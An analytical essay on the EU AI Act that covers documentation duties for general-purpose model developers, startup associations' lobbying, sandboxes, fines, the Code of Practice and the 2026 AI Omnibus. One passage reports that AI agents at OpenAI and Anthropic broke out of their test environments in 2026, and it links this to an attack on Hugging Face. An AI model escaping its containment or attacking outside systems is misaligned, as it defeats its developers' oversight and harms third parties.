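There is some evidence on whether the prospect of model rules discouraged investors. In the 2022 survey, 73% of the venture capital firms expected the Act to make European AI startups less competitive, but only about 15 firms took part. One German investor saw no trend towards funding large models unless governments also put in money. A year later, in the days around the political deal, Mistral raised €385 million at a $2 billion valuation, Meyer reported. Investors had known since June that Parliament wanted to regulate such models. One exceptional company is not enough to settle the question, but a documentation duty seems a small burden compared with the cost of training a model.

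### The objection from the firms downstream

On 27 November 2023, with the trilogues stuck on foundation models, *Le Monde* published *Renoncer à un encadrement juridique ambitieux de l'intelligence artificielle* (Bengio, Chatila and Miailhe, 2023), an appeal by fourteen AI specialists, including the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. The signatories wrote that foundation models are notoriously unreliable and that even their designers do not understand precisely how they work. If the law put nearly all the burden on firms that build on these models, European makers of cars, aircraft and medical products could be held solely responsible for the models' faults. The signatories wanted developers to supply full and intelligible documentation, and independent experts to test each model before its release and regularly afterwards.

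The recruitment firm is in the same position on a smaller scale. It can correct its tool's scores or switch to another model, but it could not comply with a duty to repair the model or document its training data.

Defenders of the uses approach reply that a firm can ask for what it needs in the contract and go elsewhere if the developer refuses. A carmaker can probably do that, but a ten-person firm renting a model through an API has to accept the standard terms or do without. Defenders also argue that developers cannot foresee how their models will be used. That is a reason not to require risk management from developers, but it is not a reason to exempt them from providing documents.

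The appeal was too optimistic about one benefit of complying. It told European developers that they would gain a label of trust, and so a competitive advantage, in Europe and abroad. But it also called for the rules to bind every provider, whatever its nationality, so every model on the European market would have to carry the label and it could not set the European ones apart there.

### The KI Bundesverband's compromise

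The KI Bundesverband printed both sides of this dispute in its own July paper. In it, Jonas Andrulis of Aleph Alpha called Parliament's Article 28b an "inappropriate upstream shift of responsibility". He objected to duties that depend on knowing how a model will be used. He also objected to the energy rules, arguing that a model's environmental impact depends on the infrastructure of whoever runs it, and to the copyright rules, arguing that worldwide copyright law is too complex to comply with.

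Sina Youn of super.AI feared that doubts about OpenAI's compliance would force super.AI to stop using the best models on the market and fall back on its own, possibly weaker ones. Youn feared this would also reduce its broad platform to a narrow product and hurt its hiring plans and next round of funding. Youn was not asking for heavier duties on OpenAI, but was worried about not knowing what the supplier had done. Andrulis objected to having to answer for what customers might do. A law can address both complaints by requiring developers to document their models without making them manage their customers' risks.

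The KI Bundesverband argued for lighter regulation of models, while Allied for Startups and France Digitale argued for none. In its July proposal, the KI Bundesverband "strongly" rejected both the Council's and Parliament's approaches, but it still outlined duties for developers of foundation models: reasonable transparency and data governance, documents for the authorities on demand, disclaimers, and documented cybersecurity tests. It also suggested benchmark tests that a certification authority would design and supervise. The high-risk duties would fall only on commercial providers that deliberately used a model for a high-risk purpose.

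Three days after the appeal in *Le Monde*, the KI Bundesverband (German AI Association, 2023) issued a statement siding with France, Germany and Italy. It wanted the Act to focus on high-risk applications and opposed a separate tier for the most capable models. But it conceded much of the other side's case, saying that firms using foundation models outnumber the developers, are often SMEs, and without enough documentation face a liability risk "that they cannot adequately manage".

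The statement also gave European developers a commercial reason to accept documentation duties. Customers who cannot judge a model's legal risk will prefer a supplier that promises to cover their legal losses. Only rich developers can afford such promises, so a lack of documentation would drive customers towards the biggest suppliers. Too little regulation can therefore also protect the dominant companies, which is the reverse of Bienert's moat argument.

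The association therefore supported "the spirit" of a compromise under negotiation that would oblige providers of general-purpose models to help the downstream providers that build the models into their systems. It wanted a clear list of minimum requirements and a clear definition of which developers had to meet them. Its two 2023 papers compare with the final Act as follows.

| Subject | KI Bundesverband in 2023 | The Act |
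|---|---|---|
| Documents for authorities | Available on demand (July) | Article 53: available on request |
| Information for firms building on the model | A defined minimum list (November) | Article 53, with a minimum list in Annex XII |
| Copyright | Only proof of compliance with existing law (November) | Article 53: a compliance policy and a public summary of training content |
| Testing | Benchmark tests, possibly under a certification authority, and documented cybersecurity tests (July) | Providers document their own tests; compulsory evaluation and security duties only under Article 55 |
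| Separate tier for the most capable models | Opposed (November) | Article 55 |

The Act and the association's position are nearly the same on information for downstream firms. Annex XII lists what a provider must give them, including the model's intended tasks, the technical means of integrating it, and the type and origin of its training data. The copyright policy is also close to what the association would accept, since it commits the provider to following existing law. The public training summary and the upper tier go further than the association wanted. The Act's testing rules for ordinary models, however, are milder than those in the July outline, which would have allowed outside supervision of the tests.

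In January 2024 it was unclear whether the German government would approve the Act, and Insurance Journal (2024) reported that Mistral and Aleph Alpha had been lobbying their governments. On 26 January the German AI association KI Bundesverband (2024) asked whether the Act's failure might do more collateral damage than its adoption. It argued that the coming European elections and the formation of a new Commission would delay any replacement, and that ordinary companies could face months of uncertainty about introducing AI. The association still wanted quick corrections and criticised the Act's definition of AI and its handling of surveillance in public spaces, but it did not mention the rules for models.

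### Harm before anyone has chosen a use

Documentation solves the recruitment firm's problem, but some risks can arise without a downstream firm. When AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their test environments in the summer of 2026, no customer had applied them to anything. A law that attached duties only to high-risk uses would have applied to no one in these cases. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the current Act.

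A defender of regulating uses could answer that hacking is already a crime, and that running an agent in a test is itself a use, with OpenAI as the user. Both points are fair, but criminal law mostly applies after the damage is done, and the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include a developer's experiments. Adding them would put safety duties on the companies that develop the most capable models, as Article 55 already does.

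Theft raises the same difficulty, because somebody who steals a model can strip out its safeguards and use it for anything. Customers' precautions can't prevent this, and only the developer can protect the model files. The KI Bundesverband accounted for theft in its July outline by asking developers for cybersecurity tests, but Allied for Startups did not mention it when arguing against any rules for models.

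These dangers come mainly from the most capable models. A startup that trains a modest model adds little to them, so they do not justify every duty on every developer. Allied for Startups could have accepted safety duties for the few largest developers without giving up its concern for small ones. That would have left it arguing about Article 53, the part of the rules from which startups that build on models have the most to gain.

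## Sandboxes, fees, fines and simpler compliance: what was asked and what became law

Associations that disagreed about Article 53 asked for much the same help for small firms. In 2022 the European DIGITAL SME Alliance sent MEPs its *AI Act Open Letter Supporting AI Innovators*, signed by 60 companies and business associations. The letter called for compulsory regulatory sandboxes, a role for SMEs in setting standards, and fines scaled to a company's size. In a *regulatory sandbox*, a firm develops and tests an AI system under a regulator's supervision before selling it. France Digitale and Allied for Startups also asked for sandboxes, as did the European AI Forum, an umbrella body that includes the KI Bundesverband, in *Digital Omnibus (Digital Package on Simplification)* (2025).

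Lawmakers granted most of these requests at least in part. But nearly all the relief goes to firms that sell AI systems, and a startup that trains a model and sells access to it gets very little.

| Request | Who asked | What the Act provides | Does it reach GPAI models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory sandboxes | DIGITAL SME | At least one per member state, alone or jointly, by August 2027 (Article 57) | No, only systems |
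| Free access to sandboxes | Allied for Startups, France Digitale | Free for SMEs, apart from exceptional costs (Article 58) | No |
| Presumption of conformity after a sandbox | Allied for Startups, France Digitale, European AI Forum | Authorities take the results "positively into account" (Article 57) | No |
| Lower assessment fees | European AI Forum | Fees fall in proportion to size (Article 62) | No, models need no conformity assessment |
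| Fines scaled to size | DIGITAL SME | A lower ceiling for SMEs (Article 99) | No, Article 101 applies instead |
| Simpler documentation | France Digitale, European AI Forum | A simplified form for high-risk systems (Article 11) | Only through recital 109 |
| A role in standard-setting | DIGITAL SME, Allied for Startups | Member states must "facilitate" it (Article 62) | Yes, if a standard covers models |

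### Sandboxes

The March 2023 joint statement published by Adigital listed five features that would make sandboxes worth a startup's time. They should be permanent, have expert regulators, suit the resources of small firms, and work on the same terms everywhere. A firm that passed the tests should also receive a *presumption of conformity*, which would require authorities to treat its system as lawful unless they found evidence that it was not. Three months later, Allied for Startups supported the presumption and asked for free access. It pointed out that startups often move country or change their product, so differing requirements between sandboxes would be especially disruptive for them.

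The associations got free sandbox access for SMEs. Under the European Commission's *Article 58*, SMEs pay nothing except "exceptional costs", which authorities may recover if the charge is fair. The detailed common rules for sandboxes have taken longer, and in April 2026 the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) still listed them among the things the Commission had to adopt. The AI Omnibus then gave member states until 2 August 2027 to open their sandboxes, a year after the original deadline.

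They did not get the presumption. The recruitment firm can ask for written proof of what it did in the sandbox, and the regulator must give it an exit report. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, authorities must take both documents "positively into account" and speed up the conformity assessment "to a reasonable extent". The European AI Forum objected that this undervalues the investment a sandbox demands and leaves startups with little help afterwards. France Digitale (2025) was still asking in October for the presumption and for a precise list of the rules from which participants would be exempt.

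The associations have a point about incentives, since a firm may not spend months in a sandbox for a report that binds nobody. But a sandbox tests one version of a system for a limited time, and up to 27 national regulators will run them. If every regulator's approval carried the same weight across the EU, firms would have good reason to choose the most lenient one. A presumption of conformity would be much safer once the common rules were in place and working.

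None of this helps with Article 53's obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models. The definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) limit sandboxes to providers of AI systems. The European AI Forum wanted any "system or model" that successfully exited a sandbox to receive the presumption of conformity, but lawmakers did not adopt that wording.

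The Omnibus allows the AI Office to open an EU-level sandbox, with priority for SMEs. France Digitale had asked for European sandboxes, but this one covers only systems that are part of very large online platforms and systems whose developer, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying model. A ten-person firm that builds a recruitment tool on an outside laboratory's model would have to use a national sandbox, while the laboratory could apply with a recruitment tool of its own. The priority for SMEs therefore helps the few small companies that train a general-purpose model and also sell a product built on it.

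### Fees, forms and standards

The European Commission's *Article 62* requires lower assessment fees for SMEs according to their size and market, but a fee arises only when an outside body does the conformity assessment. Among the sensitive uses on the Act's list, that currently applies only to biometric systems, such as facial recognition. The recruitment firm checks its own tool, so it pays no fee. A small maker of AI-based medical devices may save a good deal. The European AI Forum also wanted EU-funded vouchers for assessments, which would be worth more to such a company than a discount.

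The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the adopted text of the Omnibus, makes simpler paperwork available to more firms. SMEs can document a high-risk system on a simplified form that outside assessors must accept. They can also meet parts of the quality-management rules in a simplified way, which the 2024 Act allowed only for microenterprises. The quality-management option excludes firms with "partner" or "linked" enterprises. A startup in which a large corporation owns a quarter of the shares would normally be excluded, although EU law makes an exception for venture capital funds.

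Model developers can cite only recital 109, under which compliance with the GPAI duties should take account of a provider's size, and SMEs should have simplified ways of complying that do not cost too much. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but create no rights, and Article 53 contains no exemption for small firms. A three-person developer could cite recital 109 to defend a short document, but would still have to produce one.

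DIGITAL SME wanted SMEs actively involved in setting standards, and Allied for Startups wanted startups included in the talks. Article 62 obliges member states to "facilitate" their participation but doesn't guarantee them money or votes. Standard-setting may matter more than the sandboxes, because a company that follows an official harmonised standard does get a presumption of conformity. Those who write the standard therefore define the easy route to compliance, and a ten-person firm can rarely spare somebody for years of committee meetings.

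The Omnibus also strengthened a rule relevant to DIGITAL SME's request to balance obligations between large developers and small firms. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The new text expressly covers suppliers of AI models, and a breach can now lead to a fine. From December 2027 the recruitment firm will have a claim on the laboratory under Article 25 as well as Article 53, and the Article 25 claim can include access for testing. The laboratory will presumably offer its standard terms, so the value of this claim will depend largely on whether regulators accept those terms as sufficient.

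### The fine for a startup with €10 million turnover

Suppose the recruitment firm grows to a turnover of €10 million and breaks the rules for high-risk systems. The maximum fine is ordinarily €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For SMEs, Article 99(6) makes it whichever is *lower*, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* shows. The firm therefore cannot be fined more than €300,000, which is 3% of its turnover.

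Article 99 caps fines for SMEs at the lower of a fixed amount and a percentage of turnover, but only for fines "referred to in this Article". The European Commission fines providers of general-purpose models under Article 101, where the ceiling is the higher of the two and SMEs have no exception. A startup with €10 million in annual turnover that trains a general-purpose model and neglects its Article 53 documentation could in law be fined up to €15 million, which is one and a half times its turnover.

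| Annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Ceiling for a high-risk system | Ceiling for a GPAI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1 million | €30,000 | €30,000 | €15 million |
| €10 million | €300,000 | €300,000 | €15 million |
| €50 million | €1.5 million | €1.5 million | €15 million |
| €1 billion (not an SME) | €30 million | €30 million | €30 million |

The two ceilings can apply to the same company. Since the Omnibus, the AI Office supervises most systems whose provider also made the model, and it fines those providers under Article 99. If a startup with €10 million turnover sold both a model and a recruitment tool, the office would supervise both and could fine the startup up to €300,000 for the tool and up to €15 million for the model.

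The Commission is very unlikely to impose the maximum fine on a small firm. Article 101 requires it to consider how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted, and to keep the fine proportionate. The EU's Court of Justice can also cancel or reduce the fine. Still, investors and insurers have to take the maximum into account. DIGITAL SME's request succeeded for the kind of firm that makes up most of its membership, but not for small model developers. The 2026 law extended lower maximum fines to somewhat larger companies but left Article 101 unchanged, and France Digitale did not ask for a change to that article in its position on the bill.

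### The Code of Practice

Providers of GPAI models can use the voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they meet their duties. While experts were drafting it, Allied for Startups signed two statements asking for something simpler.

Allied for Startups' *Industry Joint Statement on the Code of Practice on General-Purpose AI* announces 12 partner organisations but lists 14. They include Adigital, Startup Hungary and Danish Entrepreneurs, but most are trade bodies for the wider technology sector, such as Germany's Bitkom. DIGITAL SME, France Digitale and the KI Bundesverband are not listed. The statement asked for lighter obligations and for legal clarity for companies that modify models. A second statement, Allied for Startups' *Industry Joint Statement Calling For Simplification of the EU GPAI Code*, described the draft code as "overly complex" and broader than the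 Act, with unnecessary burdens "especially" for startups.

Neither announcement specifies a requirement that should be removed, which makes the complaint hard to test. The Code's longest chapter, on safety and security, is relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk. Most startups that develop models would use the two shorter chapters, on transparency and copyright.

For those startups, the most useful part of the final Code is probably its standard documentation form, which spares small developers from working out what Article 53 requires. The Act also requires the AI Office to ensure that reporting commitments under such codes reflect the signatories' size and capacity. Signing also helps under Article 101, because the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. But the Omnibus confirms that a code of practice gives no presumption of conformity,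 so model developers lack the assurance the associations sought for firms leaving a sandbox.

### Calls for delay

On 3 July 2025, nearly 50 chief executives of large European companies asked the Commission for a two-year "clock-stop" on the rules for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. The Commission refused a general postponement at that stage, and the GPAI duties began to apply a month later.

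Company heads, not the associations, sent the letter. The associations' own papers that autumn concentrated on the high-risk rules. They complained that the harmonised standards, which small firms expect to follow in order to comply, were late. In October, DIGITAL SME reported that most of the standards were still drafts and that enforcement was behind schedule (MLex's *AI Act's enforcement is behind schedule, European Digital SME Alliance says*). That month it also argued for delaying enforcement.

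The European AI Forum asked for 12 to 24 more months on the high-risk rules, arguing that companies need at least a year to put a standard into practice. This request comes from the Forum's own paper, so it is only indirect evidence of what the KI Bundesverband wanted. In *Digital Package and Omnibus* (2025), dated the same day as the Forum's paper, France Digitale made the same complaint about standards but did not ask for a postponement. It asked for clear guidance, assessment templates and standards to be published well before the deadline, and warned that simplification must not be used to weaken EU digital law.

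### The AI Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, which would have delayed the high-risk rules until standards and other support were available. Even without that support, the rules would have started by 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and by 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Commission said that delays with standards and national authorities risked "significantly increasing the compliance costs" for businesses.

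Allied for Startups' *AFS' Position on the Digital and AI Omnibus Proposals* welcomed the bill but asked for "clear, fixed timelines". In March 2026, France Digitale opposed the Commission's mechanism outright and asked for the two latest dates to be fixed instead, with guidelines ideally six months earlier.

Lawmakers adopted those dates in July 2026. The recruitment firm gained 16 months, and makers of regulated products gained a year. Fixed dates make it easier for a startup to plan hiring and fundraising than if the rules could start earlier, whenever the Commission judged the support ready. The standards could be late again, but the Commission's mechanism would not have protected against that either, because its latest dates were the same. The law requires the Commission to have support ready "in due time", which is weaker than the six months France Digitale wanted.

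On other points the associations got roughly half of what they asked for:

- France Digitale welcomed the idea of dropping companies' duty to train staff in using AI. The law keeps a duty to support such training but no longer requires any particular level of knowledge.
- The European AI Forum wanted to abolish registration for systems that escape the high-risk category despite a sensitive use. Providers still have to register them, with less information.
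- Allied for Startups wanted the rules to recognise fast-growing firms that the SME definition misses. The law extends several measures to *small mid-caps*, companies with up to 749 staff, but that is still a test of size and not of growth.

France Digitale and the Forum also wanted more freedom to use sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias. The law keeps the strict necessity test that the Forum wanted to relax, but extends the permission to providers of other systems and models. This is one of the few parts of the Omnibus that directly helps model developers. It could also help the recruitment firm check whether its tool disadvantages disabled applicants.

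The Omnibus did not postpone the GPAI duties, which already applied, as the European Commission noted in its proposal. For downstream firms this is better than the two-year pause for both models and systems that the chief executives wanted. The laboratory must already give its customers information about its newer models, and from August 2027 it must do the same for older ones. The recruitment firm must comply by December 2027, so it should have the laboratory's documents before then. The pause would have delayed the firm's access to those documents as well as its deadline.

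### Size, risk and the cost of complying

The obvious objection to relief for small firms is that a company's size is a poor guide to the harm it can do. A ten-person firm can sell its recruitment tool to a hundred employers, and an applicant the tool wrongly rejects is harmed just as much as if a large company had developed it.

For high-risk systems, the Act largely meets this objection by reducing paperwork without reducing protection. The simplified form must still show that the system meets the requirements, and a small provider's quality management must still be rigorous enough to ensure compliance.

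The lower fine is harder to defend, because turnover is a poor measure of a startup's means. A company with €1 million in sales and €100 million from investors can still be an SME, and its fine for breaking the high-risk rules would be capped at €30,000. Model developers often raise large sums before they have many customers. This is a reason to leave Article 99(6) out of the GPAI rules, at least where safety is at stake, but it is a much weaker reason when a small developer files poor documentation for a modest model. Lawmakers could have given SMEs a lower ceiling for breaches of Article 53 and kept the full one for Article 55, which would have matched fines to risk more closely than either rule they chose.

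The case for relief rests on the cost of compliance, for which there is little public evidence. The European AI Forum wrote that preparing a high-risk system for compliance can cost "tens of thousands of euros", but it gave no source and has an interest in a high figure. Its reasoning is still sound, because much of the work is the same whatever the firm's size. A bill of €50,000 would take 5% of a €1 million turnover but 0.5% of a €10 million one. The Forum's figure is for high-risk systems, so it can't be used to estimate what Article 53 costs a small model developer, who has no conformity assessment to prepare.

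The Omnibus attributes a "heavier than expected" burden to late standards and late national authorities. *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, the 2025 interview study, pointed to overlapping laws. Both problems call for remedies other than exemptions based on company size. The European AI Forum complained, for example, that data protection law and the AI Act require two similar impact assessments. The Omnibus now lets a company that has done the data protection assessment refer to it in the AI Act assessment, which saves work for firms of every size without reducing anyone's protection.
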